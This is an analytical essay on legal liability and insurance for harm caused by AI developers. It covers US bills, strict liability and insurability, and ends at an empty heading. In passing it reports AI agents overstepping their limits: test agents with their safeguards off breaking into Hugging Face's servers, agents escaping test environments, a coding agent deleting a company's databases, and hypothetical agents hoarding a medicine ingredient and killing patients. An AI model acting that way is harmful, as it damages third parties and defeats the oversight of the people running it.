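Most ways to make an AI developer pay under American law require proof that somebody or something was at fault. Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if the courts see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to show that the developer was negligent in testing, releasing, monitoring or safeguarding its model. That is hard while the industry has few settled safety practices for a court to compare the developer's conduct with. Calo still expects negligence law to push companies towards better controls, as it has in computer security.

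Lior is less worried about the opacity of AI models. She argues that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the software. The same is arguably true of an agent that breaks into another company's servers. Fault would be harder to prove if an agent gave plausible but ruinous financial advice, because the advice would not be an obvious violation.

Product liability is stricter, because a company that sells a defective product can owe damages even if it was careful. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court let such a claim proceed against the developer of a chatbot that had allegedly contributed to a minor's suicide. But the victim has to prove a defect, and the rule applies to commercial sellers, whereas OpenAI had not sold anyone the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

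Weil and colleagues think courts could also plausibly hold designers or users liable for AI agents that act for them, just as employers are liable for their employees. Someone would still have to decide whether the designer or the user counted as the employer.

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would write product liability for AI into federal law. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that a developer would be liable for an unreasonably dangerous or defective system even if the developer had exercised "all possible care". A court could infer a design defect from an accident if accidents of that kind ordinarily result from design defects. The sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, defines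 a developer broadly enough to include a company that builds a system for its own use, so the Act might cover internal tests like OpenAI's.

The act also has an unusual answer to the judgment-proof problem. If the developer is insolvent or outside the court's reach, the deployer owes what the developer would have owed. This would give businesses a good reason to check whether a developer is insured before choosing its model. But the rule would be a poor remedy for victims of a small deployer, which may have even less money than the developer. The summary lists no cap and no duty to insure.

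Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 would allow claims against developers for strict liability, negligence and breach of warranty, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). A bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis would instead give developers immunity when licensed professionals use their products, provided the developers publish key information about the model, as PYMNTS reported.

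After the Hugging Face breach, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which bases liability on fault. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards. It could also face criminal charges. A developer with reasonable safeguards would owe nothing under this bill, however large the damage. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, released on 7 October, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

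The Trump administration has rejected new safety rules and says it will rely on liability instead. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the creators of AI should be liable for what they build and urged it not to exempt them (FedScoop, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). On 9 October, the administration's new Super Intelligence Force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that legal experts doubt whether existing laws are strong enough for this approach, and that few precedents settle whether the developer or the user should pay. If Calo is right, developers would be liable only when a victim can prove what went wrong inside the developer's laboratory.

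AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that Democrats will hold both chambers from January 2027 and plan to clarify when AI companies are liable. Trump could veto such a bill, and an override needs two-thirds of each chamber, so a state may well adopt strict liability first. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. Leake & Andersson note that the order does not address liability for harm, so the fate of a state law like the Future of Life Institute's is uncertain.

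### A criminal with an openly released model

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can copy, alter and run it. Suppose a criminal strips the safeguards from such a model and uses it to shut down a power grid, causing $5 billion in damage. The criminal is liable but cannot pay. Weil and colleagues make the same point about terrorists, who will hardly be deterred by the threat of a lawsuit. A fund would pay the victims only if the law also made someone else liable.

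The AI LEAD Act probably would not hold the original developer strictly liable if a criminal removed the safeguards from an openly released model and used it to attack critical infrastructure. The act's strict liability has an exception for harm that results from a substantial modification of the system, and removing the safeguards appears to be one. The act would treat the criminal as a developer for making the modification, so victims would have to sue the criminal. The Institute for Law & AI's list covers the attack on two grounds, because it involved misuse of an openly released model and because it targeted critical infrastructure. Trout's rule also has no exception for harm caused by criminals, and the triggers he suggests include attacks with chemical or biological weapons.

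Under the Future of Life Institute's bill, the original developer would owe the $5 billion if the attack was reasonably foreseeable and happened within five years of the release. But suppose a small firm had removed the safeguards and republished the model before the criminal found it. The bill exempts that firm from strict liability because it never trained a frontier model, so victims would have to sue it for negligence. The case for developer-only liability assumes that the developer can prevent harm at the lowest cost, but here the small firm could have prevented the attack at no cost by leaving the safeguards in place.

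A developer that releases a model's weights can't recall them or monitor how people use them, so liability can mainly influence what it builds into the model and whether it publishes. If a release adds a 0.2% chance each year of the $5 billion attack, the expected harm is $10 million a year, or about $50 million over the five years. A strictly liable developer would publish if it expected to gain more than that. But much of the benefit of an open model goes to researchers and small businesses rather than the developer, so some developers would withhold models that are worth publishing. The five-year limit reduces this problem and gives an insurer a date after which it can close its books. The Institute for Law & AI also asks Congress to require safeguards that users can't easily remove, which would lower the 0.2% chance of an attack.

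### An agent that does something no expert foresaw

Kovac worried that courts would excuse developers for harm that nobody could predict. Suppose thousands of companies use purchasing agents built on one model. An interaction that no expert had considered leads the agents to hoard an ingredient of a common medicine, and 300 patients die before anyone notices.

A trigger based on the amount of harm covers this accident, since 300 deaths are well above the Future of Life Institute's threshold of 100. A trigger based on a list of dangers may miss it, because nobody could have put it on the list. The accident involved no weapon and no attack on critical infrastructure. Trout leaves both options open, suggesting that lawmakers might define Critical AI Occurrences by monetary thresholds, specific technical failures, type of threat, or who and what suffers harm. The amount of harm is the safer choice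 if the aim is to cover unforeseen harms.

The next obstacle is foreseeability. The Future of Life Institute's bill makes developers liable for "all catastrophic harm" their models cause and bars the defence that a model acted unexpectedly. That comes closer than the other proposals to closing Kovac's gap. But the bill also classes AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity under common law, and a developer's lawyers would surely argue that the usual limit to foreseeable harm still applies. The words "reasonably foreseeable" appear in the clause on openly released weights but not in the general rule, which suggests that the drafters omitted them from the rule on purpose. In that case, the families of the 300 patients could recover if the model ran on the developer's servers, but perhaps not if the developer had released its weights openly.

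The AI LEAD Act would help these families less. It allows a defect to be inferred only from the kind of accident that ordinarily results from a defect. An unprecedented accident has no ordinary cause, so the families would need an expert to find the flaw in the design.

Strict liability gives a developer a reason to take precautions that work against many harms, including ones it could not foresee. The developer could not have taken a precaution against hoarding in particular, but it could have tested the agents for longer, released them to 50 companies before thousands, or kept a way to switch them all off within an hour. An insurance premium may not give it the same reason, because Trout observes that insurers charge extra for uncertainty, and they may charge a careful developer the same extra as a careless one.

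## When compulsory insurance restores care and when it weakens it

Compulsory liability insurance makes a developer pay in advance for the harm it could cause. Shavell proved in 1986 that compulsory full cover leads the insured to take the right amount of care if insurers can observe that care, and no care if they can't.

### What the insurer can see

The developer in the earlier example has $20 billion in assets and a 1% chance each year of doing $100 billion of harm, and a $200 million precaution would halve that chance. A fair premium is the chance of the accident multiplied by the cover. For full cover, an insurer who can check for the precaution charges $1 billion without it and $500 million with it, so the developer gains by taking the precaution. In the notation of Shavell's model, a premium of p(x) · L makes the developer minimise the cost of precaution plus the expected harm, x +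 p(x) · L, which is also what society wants minimised.

An insurer that can't check whether a developer takes care has to charge the same premium either way. A fully insured developer loses nothing in an accident, so it has no reason to spend on care. The insurer knows this and charges $1 billion.

A cheaper precaution, such as having trained staff watch the riskiest tests around the clock, might also be available for $50 million and work just as well.

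| Yearly cost to the developer | No insurance | Full cover, insurer sees care | Full cover, insurer can't see care |
|---|---|---|---|
| No precaution | $200 million | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| The $200 million precaution | $300 million | $700 million | $1.2 billion |
| The $50 million precaution | $150 million | $550 million | $1.05 billion |

In this example, compulsory insurance makes the judgment-proof developer less careful, although the law is meant to solve the judgment-proof problem. Without insurance, the developer takes the $50 million precaution because it saves $100 million in expected damages. With full cover from an insurer who can't see the precaution, the developer no longer saves anything by taking it, and so drops it. The accident becomes twice as likely, and society loses $450 million a year, which is the extra expected harm minus the money saved on care.

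Shavell describes an electric utility worth $200 million that has to buy a $1 billion policy for its nuclear plant. The utility might then cut back on inspections and staff training if doing so didn't affect its premium or cover. He expected insurers to find equipment easier to verify than behaviour. An auditor can confirm that an AI developer has software to detect escapes from a test environment, but it is harder to check whether anyone responds to its alarms at night.

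Compulsory insurance does some good even when the insurer cannot observe the developer's precautions. The dangerous system in the earlier example earned $400 million a year, and its uninsured developer ran it because it expected to pay only $200 million in damages. If the developer had to pay a $1 billion premium, it would shut the system down. The victims of any accident would also receive $100 billion instead of $20 billion.

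### Insuring only the shortfall

Full cover weakens care because it protects the $20 billion that the developer could have paid itself. A law can avoid most of this effect by letting developers count their own assets towards the required sum and insure only the rest. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, reports that most of the statutes he examined let people do this.

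Under such a rule, the developer would buy about $80 billion of cover and keep its own money at risk, less a premium of roughly $400 million. The $50 million precaution would save it 0.5% of $19.6 billion, or $98 million, so it would take the precaution even though the insurer can't observe it. The saving is $2 million smaller than without insurance because the developer can't lose in an accident what it has already spent on the premium, an effect Shavell calls premium-related moral hazard.

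The policy should also pay only after the developer's own money runs out. If it paid first, a $50 billion accident would cost the developer nothing beyond its premium. Someone has to check that the developer has its $20 billion in a form that victims can collect. Even under this rule, the developer won't take the $200 million precaution unless the insurer can see whether it has.

### Minimum assets, or no insurance at all

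An operator with more than $40 billion in assets saves more in expected liability than the $200 million precaution costs. A minimum asset requirement slightly above that level would therefore make everyone who runs the system careful, without an insurer having to monitor them. Shavell shows that the best minimum is always below the full amount of the harm, because someone whose assets nearly equal the harm already has nearly the right incentives, and the loss from excluding them outweighs the benefit.

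If insurers can observe care, the best insurance requirement is better than the best asset requirement, because it makes people more careful as well as controlling who takes part. If they can't, either may be better. In one of Shavell's examples, an activity has a 10% chance of causing $100 of harm, however careful people are. It is worth $15 to a third of people and $5 to the rest, so only the first group should take part, since the expected harm is $10. An asset rule has to require $50 to keep the second group out, because their expected damages reach $5 only at that level. This also excludes anyone in the first group with less than $50. Under an insurance rule, everyone who takes part pays a $10 premium, which keeps the second group out and admits anyone in the first group who has $10. Insurance does well here because care doesn't affect the risk, so weakening it does no harm. The asset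 rule can be better when care matters a great deal and insurers can't observe it.

The comparison also depends on whether care reduces the chance of an accident or the damage it causes. The $200 million shutdown system halves the damage, but it saves nothing for a developer with $20 billion, because even half the damage would exceed the developer's assets. An asset rule would have to require $70 billion before a developer would buy the system, whereas an insurer that can observe the system would take $500 million off the premium. Kim and Koh, in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, rework Shavell's model for care that reduces damage and find that it can be best to ban judgment-proof people from the activity.

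Banning liability insurance makes sense only in the worst case, when insurers can't observe developers' precautions and developers would buy full cover anyway. The ban would preserve the $50 million precaution, but it would leave victims of a $100 billion accident with $80 billion in uncompensated losses. It would also change little, because judgment-proof developers have little reason to buy cover voluntarily. A government that doubts insurers' ability to monitor developers can instead leave insurance optional.

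### What insurers can do about risk

In Shavell's model the insurer either sees care or doesn't, but a real insurer can decide how hard to look. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, collects the methods that insurers use:

- They charge careful customers less. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers nuclear plants, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adjusts each premium to what it finds.
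- They leave part of each loss with the customer, through a deductible.
- They refuse cover to customers who skip a precaution. Cyber insurers, for example, often require a second proof of identity at login.
- They refuse to pay when a customer has broken the terms of the policy.
- They pay for safety research. American car insurers fund an institute that rates how well cars protect people in crashes.
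- They lobby for stricter rules, as car insurers did for airbags.

An insurer that refuses to pay for a careless developer's harms punishes the developer, but it also leaves the victims unpaid if the developer is bankrupt. To protect victims, the insurer has to pay them first and then try to recover the money from the developer.

All these methods reduce harm overall only if they outweigh the moral hazard from insurance. Trout thinks this is most likely for rare catastrophes that hit outsiders. A company whose product injures its own customers loses sales, so the market already gives it some reason to be careful. Shavell likewise thinks insurance requirements tend to do harm when a firm's victims are its own customers. A company faces less of that pressure if its test system shuts down a stranger's power grid. Trout adds that founders tend to be overconfident and that competition for market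 share leads companies to neglect safety.

The evidence on pollution broadly supports Trout. In the studies he cites, insurance for frequent, small spills sometimes increased pollution, while insurance for catastrophic ones, such as leaks from underground storage tanks, appears to have reduced harm. An insurer can lose money on many small claims for years and adjust its prices as it learns, but it has to study the risk of an accident that might bankrupt it beforehand. People in the industry told Trout that policies above roughly $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones.

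### A narrow mandate without captives

Trout worries most about a law that requires broad coverage with low limits. Suppose thousands of developers and deployers each had to carry $100 million of insurance for all kinds of AI harm. Insurers would compete for these customers, exclude catastrophes where they could, and set premiums mostly by waiting to see what claims came in. Inspecting each customer would cost too much.

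Trout instead proposes compulsory cover only for the few frontier developers, and only for named catastrophes. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover from an insurer with a high financial rating, and the policy could not exclude chemical, biological or nuclear harm, or attacks on critical infrastructure. Because ordinary insurers would probably refuse to offer so much, Trout would encourage developers to form a mutual, and would threaten to make the insurance industry pool the risk if they didn't.

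He would also forbid developers from meeting the requirement through a captive, an insurer owned by the single company it insures. Many large companies use captives to save on overheads and to buy reinsurance directly. But when a developer pays its own captive, the premium stays within the company, and no outside insurer checks an overconfident chief executive's view of the risk. If the richest developers insured themselves this way, smaller ones would also have to find cover in a market without them.

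The Shavell model gives less support to a ban on captives than Trout does. If a developer's captive really held $100 billion, the developer would bear the whole loss and have every reason to be careful. The ban helps only if developers misjudge their own risks, or if competition makes them ignore what they know. Trout argues that both are true of frontier AI. These claims about the people who run the companies are plausible, but they don't follow from the companies' lack of money.

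The amount of cover is a bigger problem. In the running example, a fair premium for $2 billion of cover is $20 million a year, and the $200 million precaution would cut it to $10 million. The developer won't spend $200 million to save $10 million in premiums and about $100 million in expected damages. The insurer has little reason to insist on the precaution either, since it too gains only $10 million. If insurers compete, a rival could win the customer by requiring less precaution. The precaution pays only once the developer's assets and cover together reach about $40 billion, so a developer with $20 billion in assets would need another $20 billion of cover, ten times Trout's minimum.

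A $2 billion policy could still be worth having for its inspections, especially if they reveal cheap precautions that the developer has overlooked. Trout's preference for a single insurer also makes sense here, since a developer couldn't switch to a more lenient one. He cites research finding that monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses. However, readers should keep in mind that Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would probably gain from such a law but did not fund his research.

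### The record in cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest test of how insurers handle risky software, and critics think it went badly. Trout writes that Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), point to insurers that failed to control moral hazard and underpriced risk to win customers. Competition also discourages safety research, because an insurer that pays to make a customer safer may lose that customer to a rival that didn't pay and can offer a lower premium.

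Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff apply the lesson to AI in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025). According to Trout, they argue that cyber insurers struggled to price individual companies' technical risk and relied on easily checked facts such as a customer's size and industry. Attackers also kept changing their methods. Some insurers hired lawyers who helped customers bury damaging information after a breach, which made lawsuits less likely and future breaches more likely.

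Trout responds that cyber insurers have priced the risk well overall. The NotPetya attack of 2017 cost insurers about $3 billion, yet claims equaled only 32.4% of American cyber premiums that year. Claims and premiums rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to the pandemic, and both have since fallen.

This shows that cyber insurers can stay in business, which matters to victims who need someone to pay them. But it is very weak evidence that insurance makes customers more careful. An insurer that charges every developer in the running example the same $1 billion will also break even, and all of them will skip the $50 million precaution. Trout concedes that good overall pricing doesn't show that insurers can tell one customer's risk from another's. He argues, correctly, that crude premiums would still discourage developers from running too many risky systems. He also argues that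 insurers could require specific precautions when they can't price them, but insurers would still need to know which precautions work.

The profits also depended partly on what insurers declined to cover. Most cyber policies either have low limits or exclude some kinds of catastrophe. Trout finds that insurers cope fairly well with dangers they know about, even when the odds are uncertain, but have badly miscalculated when nobody had considered the danger. Insurers had not priced in terrorism on the scale of the 11 September 2001 attacks, and afterwards they largely stopped offering affordable cover for it. Many AI catastrophes may be unforeseen in this way, although Trout fairly asks whether governments foresaw the attacks any better.

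Under a negligence rule, an insurer can reduce its claims by helping a developer hide evidence of carelessness, or by keeping safety standards low across the industry so that nobody looks careless. Both tactics are much less effective under strict liability, where carelessness is irrelevant, so Trout favours combining strict liability with compulsory insurance. Strict liability still leaves some reason to hide evidence, because victims must show that the developer's system caused the harm.

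### Victims who already have insurance

Liability insurance can also be an expensive way to compensate people, because many of them already have first-party cover. Suppose an AI system causes a power cut that does $100 billion of damage, and the victims' own health, property and business policies cover $40 billion of it. If the developer must insure the full $100 billion, that $40 billion is insured twice. Either some victims collect twice, or their insurers pay them and then sue the developer's insurer to recover the money. The lawsuit gives victims no extra compensation, and policyholders pay for it through their premiums.

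A first-party insurer also knows its customer, whereas a liability insurer has to price the losses of strangers it can't identify in advance (Faure and Li, 2022, *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance*). For example, a property insurer can inspect a hospital's backup generator, but an AI developer's liability insurer may not even know which hospitals depend on the model.

If compensation were the only aim, making potential victims insure themselves might therefore be cheaper. Shavell reaches a similar conclusion for cases where compulsory liability insurance would make injurers careless. But the hospital's insurer has no influence over the developer, and the recovery lawsuits that make liability insurance expensive also shift the cost of harm to the developer. So the objection is strong when the developer's insurer can't observe how careful the developer is, because the extra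 cost then adds little or no safety, and much weaker when it can.

### A registry for AI agents, and an insurer who pays first

Insurers can see how much care a developer takes by requiring an inspection before they provide coverage. The lawyer Curtis Karnow proposed such a scheme, a "Turing registry", in *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* (1996). A developer would submit an AI agent to the registry, which would test it, certify it and charge a premium that rose with the risk. If a certified agent was later involved in an accident, the registry would pay the victims regardless of fault. Karnow expected the scheme to enforce itself because businesses would refuse to let uncertified agents into their systems.

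If the registry could tell whether an agent had the $200 million precaution built in, it could halve the premium and restore the developer's incentive. But certification only describes an agent as it was on the day of the test. Developers update their models often, and the same model may behave differently once a customer connects it to new tools. The agents that broke into Hugging Face would probably never have reached a registry, since OpenAI was still testing them with their safeguards off. So a registry for AI would have to inspect laboratories as well as products, as American Nuclear Insurers inspects power plants.

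Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the people injured, including the person in the driving seat. An injured cyclist doesn't have to work out whether the software, a sensor or the owner was to blame. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. Owners still have some reason to be careful, because they can lose their own compensation if they knowingly fail to install a safety-critical update.

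European motor insurance works in much the same way, according to Faure and Li. Victims can claim directly from the insurer, and the insurer can't refuse to pay them on the grounds that its customer broke the terms of the policy.

The effect on manufacturers depends on whether the insurer, after paying the victim, can prove that the car's software was defective. If it can, the manufacturer bears the loss. Otherwise the insurer does, and owners' premiums eventually rise. Insurers can still charge more for models that crash often, which gives buyers a reason to choose safer cars and manufacturers a reason to build them. This works because there are enough crashes to compare models.

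A rule that the insurer pays victims first and then claims against the developer is harder to apply to frontier AI. A hospital's insurer could pay everyone harmed by the hospital's AI agent and then claim against the developer, but there are no statistics on AI catastrophes comparable to those on car crashes, and one fault in a widely used model could bring claims on every deployer's insurer at once. If agents escape from a developer's own tests, there is no deployer to insure, so the rule would have to require the developer's insurer to pay first.

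### When to make insurance compulsory

In 2020 the European Parliament called for compulsory liability insurance for everyone who operates "high-risk" AI. Faure and Li object that a system can be high-risk without putting its operator at risk of insolvency. Software that ranks job applicants, for example, may be high-risk under European law because it can discriminate, but the resulting claims would not necessarily bankrupt the company using it. Faure and Li would require financial cover only where there is evidence that an AI system could do serious damage and that the liable party could not pay.

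Faure and Li would also place the duty to insure on a single party, the one that controls the activity, as motor insurance does by attaching the policy to the car. Requiring the developer, the deployer and the software supplier each to insure the same accident would multiply the cost. The others could remain liable, and the insurer could recover money from them afterwards. Faure and Li would not necessarily cap liability either, because a law can limit the insurance a company must buy without limiting what it owes. They warn against making developers prove that their AI did not cause the harm, since that may be impossible to prove and the risk could become uninsurable.

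Trout's narrow mandate meets most of these conditions, but the two proposals differ on captives and other forms of self-insurance. Faure and Li would accept any reliable proof that a company can pay, including its own reserves, a bank guarantee or a captive. They point out that BP had no insurance for the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill and still paid enormous sums from its own funds. That is a good argument if the aim is to compensate victims, but it does not address Trout's worry about developers that can pay but misjudge the risk. BP's ability to pay did not prevent the spill. A law could accept a developer's own reserves as proof that it can pay and still require an outside insurer to take on enough of the risk to make inspections worthwhile.

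They also disagree about timing. Faure and Li would make insurance compulsory only once the market offers enough of it, because otherwise insurers would in effect decide which AI systems may operate. Trout would impose the duty first, because he doubts that insurers will ever cover catastrophes without it. The history of nuclear insurance, which emerged only after governments intervened, supports Trout's view. But requiring a developer to buy $100 billion of cover that nobody sells would amount to banning its system, as Faure and Li fear. A legislature could start with an amount that insurers can supply and raise it on a fixed timetable. Until the required cover reached tens of billions of dollars, though, developers in the position of the one above would still have too little reason to buy the $200 million precaution.

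## What private insurers can and cannot cover

Specialist AI policies pay at most about $50 million. In the running example, a developer needs about $40 billion in combined assets and cover before the $200 million precaution is worth buying. Part of that gap exists because the market is young, and insurers may close that part as they gain experience. The rest exists because some AI harms lack the features that make a risk insurable.

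### What makes a risk insurable

An insurer can cover a risk if it can estimate the chance of a loss, if losses strike its customers independently, if there is a limit to what it might owe, and if customers can afford the premium. Car crashes meet all these conditions. The insurance scholar Baruch Berliner drew up a longer list of nine. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, applies his list to generative AI (models that produce text, images or code). It reports that generative AI fails three conditions outright, because nobody knows the maximum loss or how often losses will occur, and insurers can't see how their customers use the technology.

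The chance of a loss is hard to estimate because past losses are a poor guide to future ones. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that the length of task an AI agent can finish alone doubles about every four months, while claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices. Insurers have managed with little data before, though for nuclear reactors, which changed far more slowly than AI models do. In the 1970s, insurers of American nuclear plants put the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 for each year a reactor ran, and a later study found they were roughly right. A government report from the same period had put it at 1 in 20,000.

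AI incidents seem to be getting less frequent per use but more severe. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, estimates that incidents doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per use fell by about 80%. Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. The sums at stake have grown. In 2022, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. Now Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is seeking more than $110 million from Google because an AI summary in Google's search results described a nonexistent lawsuit against Wolf River, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*.

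An insurer can easily cap what it owes on one policy by writing a limit into the contract. The limit protects the insurer but leaves victims with the rest of the loss. It also gives the insurer little protection if all its policies pay out at once.

### When customers share a model

Suppose an insurer sells a $10 million policy to each of 1,000 businesses, and each business has a 1% chance a year of a loss that uses up its policy. The insurer expects ten claims a year, costing $100 million. If the losses are independent, the number of claims will usually stay close to ten. There would be more than 20 about once in 670 years, so an insurer with $200 million could pay every claim in almost any year.

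Now suppose all 1,000 businesses use the same model, and the 1% is the chance that it fails for all of them at once. The average cost is still 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $10 billion in the other one. If the model failed in the tenth year, the insurer would have collected $1 billion in fair premiums to cover the $10 billion it owed.

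The insurer therefore needs far more capital, which is money that investors put at risk in return for a profit. In the table below, the insurer holds enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200, as European law requires, and investors want an extra 8% a year on it. In the middle column, equal numbers of customers use each of three models, which fail independently. All the figures are illustrative.

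| | Independent losses | Three shared models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |
| Funds the insurer needs | $190 million | $3.3 billion | $10 billion |
| Yearly premium per policy | $107,000 | $359,000 | $892,000 |

When all customers use the same AI model, each pays almost nine times the $100,000 that their cover costs the insurer on average. Nearly all the extra goes to investors for keeping $9.9 billion available to pay claims. Adding customers doesn't help, because a bad year would cost $100 billion if 10,000 businesses used the same model.

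The real market is probably closest to the middle column. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models for over 80% of business use, according to Trout and colleagues. Each offers several models, and most application developers keep a second supplier ready. These alternatives help when a model stops working, but not when it keeps running and gives wrong answers that nobody has noticed. Some events would also affect customers of all three companies, such as hackers finding a weakness in the software that most agents use to connect to other programs, or a court ruling that widens liability for every policyholder on the same day.

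Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, AI Central reports. He worries about a fault in a widely used model that sets off thousands of claims together. CSIS considers insurers' lack of information the most fundamental problem, and thinks that solving it would make the others easier. That is true of pricing one customer's risk, but even an insurer that knew everything about a shared model would still need the money to pay $10 billion in claims if the model failed.

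### Which AI harms insurers can cover

*Understanding AI risk*, a 2026 study by Martin Eling, an insurance economist at the University of St. Gallen, sorts AI harms by how insurable they are. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*, Eling thinks insurers can manage operating errors with clear causes and limited losses, some liability claims, and cyberattacks that use AI. He thinks it is much harder to insure failures that hit many organisations at once, losses for which responsibility is unclear, and extreme scenarios with little history.

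By this test, an insurer could cover a hospital whose AI agent sends patients the wrong appointment letters, and probably also a $10 million clean-up like the hypothetical one at Hugging Face. But the case in which purchasing agents hoarded a medicine ingredient and caused 300 deaths would fail every part of the test. Thousands of companies were involved, no single one clearly caused the shortage, and no expert had foreseen it. Making the developer strictly liable would settle who was responsible, but it wouldn't make such losses less correlated or easier to predict.

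Eling also examined four databases of AI incidents and lawsuits, in which the number of cases grew by 29.7% to 62.2% a year. He warns against treating these figures as estimates of insurers' losses, since more reporting and wider use of AI also raise the counts. The level of human oversight might still help insurers choose customers. In the OECD's database, the rate of physical harm was more than twice as high for unsupervised systems as for fully supervised ones, although the two groups may do different kinds of work. Eling recommends narrow policies with low limits, priced using scenarios.

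Trout and colleagues expect private markets to offer limited cover for catastrophes that cost less than about $50 billion, such as the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, in which a faulty software update cost the United States tens of billions of dollars. They expect virtually no private cover above that amount. The $100 billion accident in the running example would cost twice as much.

### The market in late 2026

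Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers cover is "silent", meaning that the policy neither explicitly grants nor excludes cover for it, Hindustan Times reports. If a hospital's AI agent recommends the wrong dose, for example, the hospital's general liability policy may pay the patient because it covers injuries.

Silent cover helps victims but does little for safety. If the insurer never asked about AI, the hospital pays the same premium whether or not a nurse checks the agent's advice. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one business in five reported having a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different people and questions, but the contrast suggests many insurers haven't looked closely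 at how their customers manage AI risk.

Insurers are preparing to exclude AI from these policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes the standard forms that most American commercial insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest excludes injury, property damage and claims such as defamation, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. CSIS reports that state regulators approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

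However, a filing only gives an insurer the option to exclude AI. Bloomberg Law reports that insurers have made limited use of exclusions so far, and the large insurer AIG told a regulator that it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions. Verisk is considering more exclusions, including for AI agents.

Marsh, the largest insurance broker, called the exclusions a "backward step" in an October letter to insurers and said it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed them. Marsh earns money by finding cover for clients, so it is not neutral, but it is probably right that exclusions will cause more disputes. Some apply to any claim "arising out of" AI output. An insurer might try to use that wording to reject a claim over a customer who slipped on a wet floor in a shop where a chatbot had planned the cleaning.

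Exclusions could make some businesses more careful, because they would have to pay for the excluded harms themselves, but if a business couldn't pay, its victims would get nothing from the insurer for those harms.

More than 90% of businesses in a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research group, said they needed insurance against AI risks, and over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. Heavy users of AI and firms that had suffered serious incidents tended to be the most interested. That should worry insurers, who lose money if cover sells best to the customers most likely to claim.

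AI-specific insurance policies are small and often narrow. CSIS puts their limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer. Cyber insurers are adding AI cover, but a $5 million policy might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). Some cyber insurers also exclude events in which one AI failure hits many customers. The magazine describes a coding agent at the software company PocketOS that deleted the company's databases in nine seconds. The agent had valid credentials, so a policy that covers break-ins might not pay for such a loss.

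The largest developers can't buy enough cover. By October 2025, OpenAI had secured only about $300 million for emerging AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which would cover 0.3% of a $100 billion loss. In a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, the head of Testudo, which insures AI risks, said the biggest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

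When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, it similarly warned investors that no single insurer, and potentially not even the whole industry, may have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Companies have legal reasons to list every danger in such filings, but people who sell insurance agree with this warning.

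*The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the think tank RAND, studies how American insurers are responding to AI, using AI incidents, lawsuits, state laws and the documents that licensed insurers file with regulators. Misinformation dominates the incidents, while the lawsuits mostly concern intellectual property, such as copyright. An insurer that set prices from incident counts alone could therefore badly misjudge its claims. RAND also identifies five ways AI could cause losses to accumulate across different types of insurance. The study's method probably captures exclusions better than new AI cover, because specialist insurers often sell through a separate market where they don't have to file their policy forms.

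### Could limits reach billions by 2030?

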